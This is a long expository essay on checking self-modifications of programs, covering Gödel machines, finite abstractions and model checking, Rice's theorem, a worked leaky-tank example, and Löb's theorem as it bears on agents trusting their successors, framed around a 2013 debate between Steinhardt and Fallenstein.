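# Checking self-modifications with finite abstractions of a program

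## Self-modifying programs and what can be decided about them

A self-modifying program can change its own instructions while it runs. A change may be small, such as swapping one sorting routine for a faster one, or it may replace the whole program. The resulting program is called the successor, and it may make further changes. A designer who wants every successor to keep some property, such as never deleting a user's files, needs a gate, which is a part of the program that accepts or rejects proposed successors.

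Logicians, AI researchers and software verification specialists have all worked on how a gate could decide whether to accept a successor program, but they disagree about which tools it needs. Some would have the gate build a simplified, finite model of each successor and check it exhaustively. Others think that a program that keeps improving itself will eventually have to rely on something more general, a justified trust in the reasoning of its successors.

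### The Gödel machine

The strictest well-known gate belongs to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, put forward as a general problem solver. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how well the machine does. In the typical case it is the total reward the machine can expect from the present step to the end of its life:

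u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's own state, including its code; Env is the state of its surroundings; r(t) is the reward at time step t; and T is the last step.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, good or bad. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms about how the hardware gets from one step to the next, what the designer knows of the environment, what earns reward, and what the initial code is, so that the proofs can concern the machine itself. The searcher runs many small proof-generating programs, which build up a proof line by line and also write a candidate replacement for the machine's code, called *switchprog*. These small programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observed fact about the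 machine's memory, and this keeps false steps out. A checking routine then tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of the "target theorem":

u(*switchprog* takes over at time t₁) > u(the present program carries on)

If it does, and enough time remains before t₁, the machine transfers control to *switchprog*. The new program may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the gate, except a few memory cells reserved for the hardware.

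The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of continuing to search, which already accounts for any better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative. The proof does not require the actual value of either side. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes very little computation to install, it may be easy to prove that switching is better without calculating either utility.

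The left-hand side is just as broad, since it covers everything the successor will do, including further rewrites. Schmidhuber counts this as one of the design's main attractions, because a single proof then justifies all the later modifications that the present one affects. It is also hard to achieve, because the machine has to prove something about a successor that will itself act on proofs. The dispute of 2013 grew out of this situation.

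The guarantee has limits, some of which Schmidhuber describes. The machine must skip any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, including those whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. The axioms can also be consistent but wrong about the hardware or the world, in which case a valid proof may justify a bad rewrite.

Later systems named after the Gödel machine no longer require a proof that a change is an improvement. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls that requirement "impractical" and relies on experiments instead. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, selects some as parents, has them modify their own code, and tests the resulting agents on benchmarks. A new agent enters the archive only if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the foundation models, the large pretrained networks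 the agents use, stay frozen in the reported implementation, so the system modifies only the agent code around them. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that proofs of improvement are hard to get for learning systems because the evidence about such systems is noisy. Its method requires a statistical certificate for each change instead, and divides a limited risk of wrong acceptance across the whole sequence of changes. The paper acknowledges that this guarantee is weaker than a proof.

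### Transition systems, runs and finite automata

Proofs about a program's behaviour require a description of that behaviour, usually a transition system. A transition system consists of a set of states and a relation that specifies which states can follow each state. A run is a sequence of states in which each can follow the one before. The Gödel machine can be described as a transition system because a fixed function F determines its next state from its current state and that of its environment: s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)).

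A thermostat makes a convenient small case. Let a state consist of the room temperature in whole degrees and the position of the heater, on or off. In each step the temperature changes first. It rises by one degree if the heater is on; if the heater is off, it falls by one degree or stays where it is, depending on the weather. Then the thermostat acts: it turns the heater on at 18 degrees or below, turns it off at 22 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting from 20 degrees with the heater on, one possible run is

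(20, on) → (21, on) → (22, off) → (21, off) → (21, off) → (20, off) → …

The weather makes this a relation rather than a function, because two different states can follow (21, off).

A finite automaton is a transition system with finitely many states. Textbook definitions include other parts, such as input symbols, that matter little here. The thermostat is a finite automaton. We can find the states it can reach by listing the starting state, adding every state that can follow a listed state, and repeating until nothing new appears. The thermostat can reach eight states, 18 to 21 degrees with the heater on and 19 to 22 with it off, connected by twelve transitions. The same procedure works for any finite automaton and always ends, which makes finite automata useful to anyone who wants certainty.

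The states of most programs can't be listed this way. If the temperature were a real number, the thermostat would have infinitely many states. A physical computer has finitely many, but too many to check one at a time. One kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 different configurations.

### Safety and eventuality properties

The properties one wants to check of a transition system are usually safety properties, eventuality properties, or combinations of the two. A safety property says that something bad never happens, for example that the room never gets warmer than 22 degrees. If the thermostat violates this property, the finite run up to the first moment above 22 degrees shows the violation. An eventuality property, which most authors call a liveness property, says that something will happen at some point, for example that the heater will come on again after it goes off. No finite run can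 refute this, because however long the heater has been off, the room may still cool down and cause it to come on.

The distinction between safety and liveness properties goes back informally to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives Alpern and Schneider's formal version. If a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of that run is enough to prove the violation. For a liveness property, every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

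Both kinds of question have definite answers on a finite automaton. The safety property holds for runs of any length because none of the eight states is above 22 degrees. To check the eventuality, which watching the thermostat might never settle, one looks for a loop that the system could repeat forever without the good event happening. The state (22, off) can follow itself, so in mild enough weather the heater never comes on again, and the claim that it will is false. The opposite claim, that a heater which is on will eventually go off, is true because the four states with the heater on form a chain that leads to (22, off) with no loop on the way.

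A single bad loop is enough to violate an eventuality, because an eventuality must hold on every run. *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* (2010) states the condition using traces, which are records of the actions a system performs. The system has the property if every complete trace contains the good action. A complete trace either continues forever or ends where the system can do nothing more, so a program that halts before performing the good action also fails.

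Both kinds of property matter to a gate because, as *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out, code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. A gate that checked only for bad events would accept a successor that sat idle. The paper adds that "eventually" is seldom what anyone needs. A user wants the result within two seconds, which is a safety property because the program has broken it once two seconds pass without a result. "The heater comes on within sixty steps of going off" is also a safety property, and it is stronger than the claim that the heater eventually comes back on.

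### Sound checks, complete checks and Rice's theorem

A check is sound if it never approves a program that violates the property. It is complete if it approves every program that has the property. Either is easy to get without the other, since a check that rejects every program is sound and one that approves every program is complete. The exhaustive search of the thermostat's eight states is both sound and complete.

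In *Automating Abstract Interpretation*, Reps and Thakur describe a family of checks that are sound but incomplete. Their simplest example tracks only the signs of numbers. If x and y are both negative, the analyser can correctly conclude that x × y is positive, which covers infinitely many pairs of numbers at once. If x is positive, x + (−x) is always zero, but the analyser tracks only a positive number plus a negative one, and that sum could have any sign. The check therefore cannot approve this program as never returning a negative result, even though it never does. Reps and Thakur call such analysis one-sided. A report that no bad state is reachable is always correct, but a report that one might be reachable leaves the question open, and the user can try again with a finer analysis.

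The reason for settling on one side is a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. It concerns sets of numbers that some program can list. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general procedure can take an arbitrary program and decide whether the set it lists has that property. In today's usual wording, every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable. Some properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain word, are easy to check.

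The thermostat example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose some procedure could tell, for every possible control program, whether it keeps the room at or below 22 degrees. For any program Q, we can write a controller that leaves the heater off while it runs Q and, if Q ever finishes, turns the heater on permanently. This controller overheats the room exactly when Q finishes. The procedure could therefore be used to tell, for every Q, whether Q finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Rice's own proof uses a similar construction.

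The theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that may decline to answer and is right whenever it does answer. Such a procedure can return "yes" for many controllers, "no" for many others, and "unsure" for the contrived one above. Rice saw no conflict here and remarked that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions".

The same paper also contains a result that applies directly to gates. If a program lists the number 7 at some point, a procedure can eventually confirm this by running the program and waiting for the 7. But no procedure can confirm every program that never lists 7 without also confirming some that do, even if it may run forever on the programs that list 7. Safety properties are of this second kind, so a sound gate for arbitrary programs will fail to approve some safe successors, whatever method it uses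 and however long it runs.

Schmidhuber thought that Rice's theorem had little bearing on his Gödel machine because the theorem concerns infinite domains, while the machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. This is a fair point, but a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible configurations, so even a finite question can be beyond the reach of direct search.

### The 2013 discussion

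In autumn 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a post called "The inefficiency of theoretical discovery" on the forum LessWrong. He argued that useful theoretical ideas often go undiscovered for no good reason, and one of his examples was a recent result by Paul Christiano on a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about itself. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on AI and verification, objected in the comments that MIRI had oversold the result. The work was motivated by Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Steinhardt doubted that this limit would matter for real systems, because people predict their own behaviour well enough and program analysts routinely prove facts about programs despite undecidability.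 Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's significance but defended the problem behind it. The longest exchange was with Benja Fallenstein, who was working on that problem and replied that undecidability had never been the worry. Steinhardt then sketched a gate that uses a finite automaton to check each change. The two disagreed about whether a self-improving program need only examine what each proposed successor will do, or must at some point accept a successor whose workings it cannot follow in detail, on the general ground that the successor reasons correctly.

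## The case for checking changes with a finite automaton

Steinhardt complained that the work on Löb's theorem lacked concrete examples, and he offered one of his own. He described a program X, written in the language C, which keeps a description of the world in an array called world_state and its current utility in a single number. X runs one loop:

```
repeat forever:
    action = chooseAction(world_state)
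    world_state = propagateWorldState(world_state, action)
    utility = calculateUtility(world_state)
```

The function chooseAction is the program's policy, which takes the state of the world and returns an action. The second function works out the state of the world after that action, and the third scores the result. A self-modification replaces chooseAction with a new function, chooseAction2, and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, which gives the modified program X2.

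The gate needs a condition that chooseAction2 must meet. Steinhardt's example was that, starting from the current state of the world, X2 should after some finite time always have a higher utility than X would have had:

there is an N such that, for all n > N, utility2(n) > utility(n)

Here utility(n) is the utility after n rounds of the loop if chooseAction stays in place, and utility2(n) is the utility if chooseAction2 replaces it. Only one of these will happen, so the gate has to compare predictions. Watching the programs for a while would not show which is better in the long run, because a new program that is behind may later move ahead permanently, and one that is ahead may later fall behind.

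The condition ignores how large the gain is and how badly X2 does before step N, so a real gate should include further conditions. It also relies on propagateWorldState to model the world, so a proof about X is only as reliable as that function is accurate. The Gödel machine has the same weakness, since its proofs depend on the designer's axioms about the world.

Steinhardt granted that the condition would be hard to check for arbitrary policies, and probably undecidable. But the system chooses which chooseAction2 to propose, so it can pick one that is easier to check, and decision procedures exist for many special cases. For example, one could divide the states of the world into finitely many pieces and draw a transition from one piece to another whenever any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. The check then becomes a question about a finite automaton, and he wrote that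 such questions are "trivially decidable". He gave no further details, but standard methods from program verification can supply them.

### The finite abstraction

Take any transition system, and write s → t if state t can follow state s. Divide the states into finitely many blocks so that each state belongs to exactly one, and write [s] for the block that contains s. The finite abstraction is a graph that has the blocks as its nodes and the following edges:

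A → B whenever some state s in A and some state t in B satisfy s → t

An abstract run is a path through this graph that starts from the block containing the program's present state.

A counter that can go up or down by one, but never below zero, has infinitely many states. *Abstraction-Based Generation of Finite State Models from C Programs* (DuVarney, 2002) divides them into two blocks, the even numbers and the odd numbers. Every step leads from an even number to an odd one or back, so the abstraction has one edge in each direction. This graph is enough to prove that a counter starting at zero is at an even number after every even number of steps, however large the counter gets.

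This kind of reasoning is sound because every real run of the program has a matching abstract run. Let s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → … be a real run. At each step i, state sᵢ lies in block [sᵢ], state sᵢ₊₁ lies in block [sᵢ₊₁], and sᵢ₊₁ can follow sᵢ, so by definition the graph has an edge from [sᵢ] to [sᵢ₊₁]. The sequence [s₀], [s₁], [s₂], … is therefore an abstract run. So if a claim about sequences of blocks holds for all abstract runs, it also holds for the program.

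The proof only needs the graph to contain every edge the definition requires. Extra edges don't affect soundness, so a checker can add an edge whenever it cannot determine whether one block leads to another. This is useful in practice because finding the exact set of edges can be hard.

The abstraction can also have spurious runs, which match no run of the real program. For example, the counter can go down from 2 but not from zero, and the two values share a block, so the abstraction contains a run in which the counter's first step from zero is downward. Because of spurious runs, the method carries over claims about all runs but not claims that some run exists. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes weak from strong preservation of properties. Weak preservation means that any property that holds of the abstraction also holds of the program, and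 strong preservation adds the converse. Weak preservation is enough for a gate that acts only on approvals.

All of this predates 2013. Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the general theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long used similar techniques to build an abstract model of a program and verify the original with it. Their method constructs the abstract model directly from the program, without first building the full model, which would often be far too large. Cousot and Cousot (1999) trace the approach to an earlier, 1992 version of that work. Much like Steinhardt, they find it attractive because existing algorithms for finite automata apply directly once a finite system replaces an infinite one.

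Tools also existed for C programs like X. DuVarney's software automatically builds the finite model from a C program and a description of how to group its data. He proved that any formula of linear temporal logic that is true of the model is also true of the program, provided the program uses pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) in a well-behaved way. Linear temporal logic expresses claims about a program's runs, with operators for "always" and "eventually". It can express Steinhardt's condition, which has the form "eventually always", once the model records which of the two programs is ahead.

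### Comparing two programs side by side

A checker can record which program is ahead by building one abstraction for X and another for X2 and running them together. Each node of the combined graph is a pair (A, B), where A is a block X might be in and B is a block X2 might be in at the same step. An edge goes from (A, B) to (A′, B′) if the first abstraction has an edge from A to A′ and the second has one from B to B′. Both programs start from the current state, so both entries of the first pair are the block containing that state.

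Pairing keeps the two programs in step, so it can show that one is better even when their ranges of results overlap. Suppose the old program earns 50 by day and 10 by night, and the new one earns 60 by day and 20 by night. The new program earns more at any given time, but its worst result, 20, is lower than the old program's best, 50. Comparing only the ranges would not show which is better. In the combined graph, day turns to night for both programs at once, so no run reaches a pair where it is day for the old program and night for the new one.

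Call a pair good if every utility that occurs in the new program's block is higher than every utility that occurs in the old program's block, and bad otherwise. The test is then as follows:

If no reachable cycle contains a bad pair, then on every run the new utility exceeds the old one from some step on.

If a run visited a bad pair twice, the steps between the two visits would form a reachable cycle containing a bad pair. So if there is no such cycle, a run visits each bad pair at most once. There are only finitely many pairs, so these visits must end. Every pair after the last visit is good, and N can be the step of that visit.

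This N may differ between runs, because a run might cycle through good pairs for a long time before reaching a bad one. A designer who wants one N for all runs can use a stricter test, which also rejects the change if any reachable cycle, good or bad, can lead to a bad pair. If a change passes this test, any bad pairs in a run must occur before the first repeated pair, so N need not exceed the number of pairs.

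The checker can look for strongly connected components instead of checking each cycle separately, since even a small graph can have an enormous number of cycles. These components are the largest groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. A node lies on a cycle exactly when its component contains another node or when it has an edge to itself. Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds all the components in time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. The checker then looks through the components for bad pairs, which takes no longer.

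The check takes time linear in the size of the combined graph, but that graph can be much larger than the two graphs it combines. Two abstractions with a thousand blocks each can produce a million pairs of blocks.

### A worked example

Imagine a leaky tank that loses half its water in every step. The program can pour water in, and the weather adds or removes up to 2 litres. The state of the world is the number of litres in the tank, x, and this number is also the utility. The tank starts with 5 litres. The old policy always pours in 10 litres and the proposed one always pours in 30, so the level in the next step, x′, is

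old: x′ = 0.5x + 10 + d

new: x′ = 0.5x + 30 + d

where d can be any number from −2 to 2 and can change at every step.

The level is a real number, so there are infinitely many states. Let seven blocks each be 10 litres wide, from 0–10 up to 60–70, with each block including its lower end but not its upper end. An eighth block holds all other levels.

We find the edges one block at a time. If the level is in the block 0–10, half the level is at least 0 and less than 5. Under the old policy, the next level is therefore at least 0 + 10 − 2 = 8 and less than 5 + 10 + 2 = 17. That range overlaps the blocks 0–10 and 10–20, so the block 0–10 has an edge to each. Repeating the calculation for every block that either policy can reach gives the following table.

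| Present block | Next level, old policy | Edges, old policy | Next level, new policy | Edges, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 8–17 | 0–10, 10–20 | 28–37 | 20–30, 30–40 |
| 10–20 | 13–22 | 10–20, 20–30 | not reachable | – |
| 20–30 | 18–27 | 10–20, 20–30 | 38–47 | 30–40, 40–50 |
| 30–40 | not reachable | – | 43–52 | 40–50, 50–60 |
| 40–50 | not reachable | – | 48–57 | 40–50, 50–60 |
| 50–60 | not reachable | – | 53–62 | 50–60, 60–70 |
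| 60–70 | not reachable | – | 58–67 | 50–60, 60–70 |

The tank can reach three blocks under the old policy, all below 30 litres, and six under the new one. Three of those six, 0–10, 20–30 and 30–40, lead only to higher blocks, and no edge leads back down to them, so every cycle under the new policy contains only blocks at 40 litres or above.

Every cycle in the combined graph follows a cycle in the new policy's graph, so the new level stays at or above 40 litres while the old level is below 30. Every pair on the cycle is therefore good, and the checker approves the change.

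The combined graph is small enough to examine in full. A run can reach 15 pairs, and each has four outgoing edges, because each block in the table has two edges under either policy. Only the first pair, in which both tanks are in the block 0–10, is bad. No edge leads back to it, so the new policy is ahead from the first step onward and N can be zero.

The same graph can be used to check other properties. Under the new policy no run reaches 70 litres, so a 70-litre tank will never overflow. A gate could require both this safety property and the improvement in utility, and check them in one pass.

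This system is simple enough that ordinary algebra gives its true behaviour, which we can compare with the abstraction. Over time the level settles between 16 and 24 litres under the old policy and between 56 and 64 under the new one. If both tanks had the same weather, the new one would be ahead by 20 litres after one step, 30 after two and 35 after three, with the lead approaching 40. The combined graph does not assume the same weather for both, so its result also covers the case in which the old tank gets the best weather and the new one gets the worst.

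An abstraction can be quite inaccurate and still answer a question that has a wide enough margin. This one is much looser than the algebra. It allows the new tank to enter the block 20–30 at the first step, although a tank that starts with exactly 5 litres goes to at least 30.5. It also allows the new tank to stay in the block 40–50 forever, although a real tank leaves that block within two steps. These runs are spurious, but the new tank is ahead in them too, so they do not prevent approval.

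### Yes, no and unsure

Steinhardt described a program analyser as taking a program and a specification and returning a proof that the program satisfies the specification, a counterexample showing that it does not, or "unsure". A model checker for finite-state systems returns only two results, either yes, or no with a counterexample (Grumberg, 2022, *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions*). "Unsure" becomes necessary when a finite model stands in for a larger program, because a counterexample in the model may be spurious.

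Fallenstein gave a short argument that a checker needs a third result besides yes and no if it has to deal with every possible policy. Suppose a checker always returned a correct yes or no about Steinhardt's condition, and let f be a policy that meets the condition. Let chooseAction2 be a policy that runs the checker on itself, then does what the old chooseAction would do if the result is yes, and what f would do otherwise. If the checker returns yes, X2 behaves just like X and never gets ahead, so the answer is wrong. If it returns no, X2 follows f and does get ahead, so that answer is also wrong. If the checker returns "unsure", it makes no mistake, but X2 follows f and is an improvement that the gate misses.

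Fallenstein did not regard this as an objection to Steinhardt's proposal, since a checker can still decide the question for useful classes of programs.

The tank example can produce all three results. The checker answers yes to the change from 10 litres to 30. Suppose instead that the program already pours in 30 litres and someone proposes reducing that to 10. The table still applies with the roles exchanged: on every cycle, the old level is at least 40 litres and the new one is below 30. A run through a finite graph eventually stays within a single strongly connected component, so from some step on, the old policy's level is always higher. This holds for all abstract runs and therefore for all real ones, so the checker can return a definite no.

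A bad pair on a cycle yields an abstract counterexample, which is a path to the cycle followed by endless repetition of it. In DuVarney's traffic light example, the light turns red and a loop then keeps it red forever, which refutes the claim that green always follows eventually. If the model is an abstraction, such a counterexample is not enough for a "no", because the real program may be unable to follow the same path. Until the checker finds out whether it can, the result is "unsure".

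This happens if the proposed policy pours in 15 litres instead of 30. From the block 10–20, the next level is then between 18 and 27 litres, so the new tank can stay in that block, as can the old one. The pair with both tanks in this block is bad, the tanks can reach it in one step, and it has an edge to itself. The checker therefore has to return "unsure", although the policy is an improvement. After n steps the new level is at least 26 − 21/2ⁿ litres and the old level is at most 24 − 19/2ⁿ, so the new tank leads by at least 2 − 2/2ⁿ litres, which is positive from the first step on. Blocks 10 litres wide are too coarse to show such a small lead, but narrower ones might.

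### Living with a checker that gives up

Steinhardt expected two objections to his method. The first was that it is weak, and he replied that the program can choose changes that are easy to reason about. The second was that a system limited to such changes would be severely hampered, and he replied that these techniques had already been extremely successful on fairly complex systems. He admitted that existing tools often fail to reach an answer and said the important question was how often. But when a tool returns "unsure", a program that modifies itself can propose a different change, whereas an engineer usually has to verify the program the company has already written.

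In the tank example, pouring in any amount above 14 litres would be a real improvement, even with the worst possible difference in weather. With blocks 10 litres wide, the checker can confirm this for policies that pour in between 22 and 30 litres. At 22 litres or more, a tank in the block 20–30 goes to at least 10 + 22 − 2 = 30 litres in the next step and never falls below 30 again, so every cycle is above the old policy's range. A system whose proposal of 15 litres came back "unsure" could try 22, which is also a larger improvement. With real proposals, though, the best available change will sometimes be the hardest to check.

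A sound checker also makes repeated attempts safe, because every change that passes has the property, however many the system proposes. If a gate relies on tests or statistics, each further attempt is another chance for a bad change to pass by luck, which is why Wu and colleagues had to divide a limited risk of wrong acceptance across a sequence of changes. This guarantee assumes that the checker has no bugs and that propagateWorldState describes the world correctly. If either assumption is false, a long search may well turn up a proposal that passes because of the error.

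Steinhardt remarked that undecidability hardly comes up in practice, but one participant in the discussion, who worked on programming language semantics, thought this understated the problem. He wrote that people in his field run into Rice's theorem all the time and deal with it by designing algorithms, and even entire languages, in which the undecidable cases cannot arise. His correction also supports Steinhardt's proposal, because a program that writes its own successors could work within the same kind of restriction.

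Steinhardt thought that the properties a gate would need are probably of a familiar type. A gate could require the old and new programs to satisfy some contract relative to each other, such as behaving similarly enough, and might then not have to prove from scratch that the successor is safe. He considered verification researchers already relatively good at proving such things. Another commenter listed properties that are fairly easy to prove about a large program even when verifying its full behaviour is infeasible, for example that it uses only certain system calls (requests to the operating system) or always finishes within a fixed number of steps. The commenter added that proving these properties falls far short of proving the program safe.

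Steinhardt meant the finite abstraction only as an example, and he mentioned stronger methods for anyone who found it too limited. One was to approximate a question by a formula of propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with words like "and", "or" and "not". A computer can always decide such formulas. He said one can construct a series of these approximations that together are equivalent to the original question. A checker that has to stop can try only finitely many of them, so it will still sometimes return "unsure", but more computing time may make this less frequent. Another method was to require every proposed change to come with a proof that it is safe, much as the Gödel machine requires a proof of improvement. This rules out changes that are safe but not provably safe, which Steinhardt did not think was much of a restriction.

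### Learning systems

A commenter challenged Steinhardt to say how anyone could prove how a neural network will behave without running it. He replied that it depends on what one wants to prove. One can prove that a network's behaviour always stays within some well-defined range, but not that it will classify the next image correctly, because it may get that image wrong. He thought researchers could also build tools to prove that the network's error on its training data will keep falling as training goes on, or to bound its error on new data from the same source. He conceded that the guarantees people want from learning systems are mostly statistical and that good techniques for verifying those did not yet exist. He attributed this to how few people had tried to develop them, not to undecidability.

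Steinhardt had already published a method for verifying systems subject to random disturbances, with applications in robotics. It used supermartingales, quantities whose expected value never rises as the system runs, to put an upper limit on the chance that the system goes far astray. In 2018 he worked with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang on verifying neural networks with a single hidden layer. Their method calculates an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do by making small changes to the network's input. For one network that recognises handwritten digits, it certified that changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range could not raise the error rate above 35 per cent. The calculation allows for more than an attacker can really do. Its limit is therefore sound but may be too pessimistic, as with the finite abstraction. The method does not cover programs that modify themselves,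 because it assumes a fixed network.

### What the proof has to be about

Steinhardt agreed with Fallenstein that a program cannot accept a modification on the ground that its modified self will do only what it has proved to be safe. Fallenstein and others at MIRI were looking for a form of logic in which something like that argument would work. Steinhardt thought the argument was a poor one, writing that the proof system "has to do some actual work". He thought researchers should use better arguments, many of them already in the literature.

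In the tank example, that work is the table of edges. The checker approves the new policy based on how pouring in 30 litres changes the level in each block, so it doesn't have to assess whether X2 reasons well.

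## The case that self-improvement needs trust in future reasoning

The tank's new policy always pours in 30 litres, so it does no reasoning that a gate could assess. Fallenstein and two MIRI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, instead considered a successor that would learn about the world, make plans its predecessor never considered, and design a successor of its own. They thought a program could accept such a successor only by arguing that it will reason correctly, and Löb's theorem makes that argument hard to make in formal logic.

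### Löb's theorem

A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference. The notation □φ means that T proves the statement φ. If T includes basic arithmetic, it can express such claims about itself, because a number can encode a proof. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is one such theory.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Anyone who relies on T believes that it is sound, so one might expect T to prove, for every φ, that □φ → φ: if φ has a proof, then φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can do this only for statements it can prove anyway:

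If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, since a consistent theory has no proof of 0 = 1. If T proved this claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Gödel's methods produce such a sentence for any φ.

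1. From a proof of L, one can always produce a proof of □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. L and □L together give φ. All of this can be shown within T, so T proves □L → □φ.
2. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L.
5. Steps 2 and 4 give a proof of φ.

### An agent that cannot approve its equal

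In an interview from August 2013, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein described a toy agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. Suppose this agent uses theory T and considers installing a faster successor that has the same goals and also acts only on proofs in T. The obvious argument for accepting the successor has three steps:

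1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is good.
2. If T proves that b is good, then b is good.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does will be good.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. It doesn't know which actions the successor will take, so it needs step 2 for every possible b. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 for every b only if it also proves that every possible action is good. T would then be inconsistent if it could also prove that even one action is bad.

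The Löbian obstacle is that the agent has to reject a successor that shares its goals, axioms and standards of proof, even though the people who built the agent would find the three steps convincing and probably relied on them.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through a more detailed version. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component, the suggester, that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes another action with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. So if T is sound, the agent never does worse than the fallback. But if T could prove the same thing about a successor by this argument, T would also prove that every possible action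 is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which means the fallback would have to be the worst action available.

The Gödel machine has almost the same design, and Fallenstein and Soares argue that it meets the same obstacle because it cannot show that a successor using the same theory is consistent. Schmidhuber's target theorem adds another difficulty because it requires a rewrite to be strictly better than carrying on. The machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, in which case it might accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. It therefore cannot prove that a given rewrite beats carrying on. If Fallenstein and Soares are right, the machine will seldom find the single proof that was supposed to justify all later modifications.

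An agent that keeps its present code still faces the problem, because it is in effect choosing an identical successor. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises the question of why an agent without trust in its future reasoning should even believe that its own continued existence is valuable.

### Running out of theories

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which approve similar ones in turn, like tiles in a repeating pattern. One way to start such a pattern is to give each successor a weaker theory. Here, one theory trusts another if it proves, for every sentence φ, that if the other theory proves φ, then φ. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from trusting itself, but a stronger theory can trust a weaker one.

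Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can accept a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ supplies the missing step 2. That successor can accept one that uses T₅. Fallenstein and Soares point out that after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

Starting at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would allow a million rewrites. A program could also start with a theory that trusts all the numbered ones, but its successor must still use some particular Tₙ, which leaves only n more rewrites. Logicians can extend the sequence much further using infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so the rewrites still run out.

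Later agents in the sequence can also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that keeps growing new ones. Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers, can prove for each height of hydra that the player always wins eventually, but it can't prove this for all heights in a single statement. A theory that also assumes that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true can do so, because it can show that Peano arithmetic has a proof for each height and conclude that the player wins at every height. An agent that replaces this theory with Peano arithmetic can no longer prove the general result.

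Another idea is to reverse the order, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. The simplest version fails because T₀ can translate its own proofs into proofs in T₁, so it ends up trusting itself and becomes inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired it by having Tₙ trust the next theory only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. T₀ can prove this for any particular n but not for all n, which blocks the translation. However, T₀ then proves that set theory contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

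Fallenstein found a better sequence, in which every theory proves only true statements. Each theory also proves that the next is right about claims of the form "at every time t, this computable condition holds", for example that the AI has not destroyed the world by time t. An agent can use these theories to justify any number of rewrites. The claims they cover are essentially safety properties, so the obstacle is less severe for safety than it first appears. Steinhardt's condition, that the new utility eventually moves ahead and stays there, does not have this form. Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to total reward when later rewards count for less, but still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

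### The millionth successor

One of Steinhardt's stronger alternatives was a gate that requires a proof of safety with every change. Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work had started with exactly this idea. The worry was that the gate seemed unable to approve the particular successors a self-improving program would try to adopt, not that it left some cases undecided.

Fallenstein also thought that Steinhardt was relying on the argument he had rejected. He reasoned that his first program is safe as long as it does not change itself, and that it accepts a change only if there is a proof that the change is safe, so whatever it turns into will be safe. Like step 2, this argument depends on inferring that a statement is true because there is a proof of it. Fallenstein considered this good reasoning, but asked why the designers should be able to use it when the program could not.

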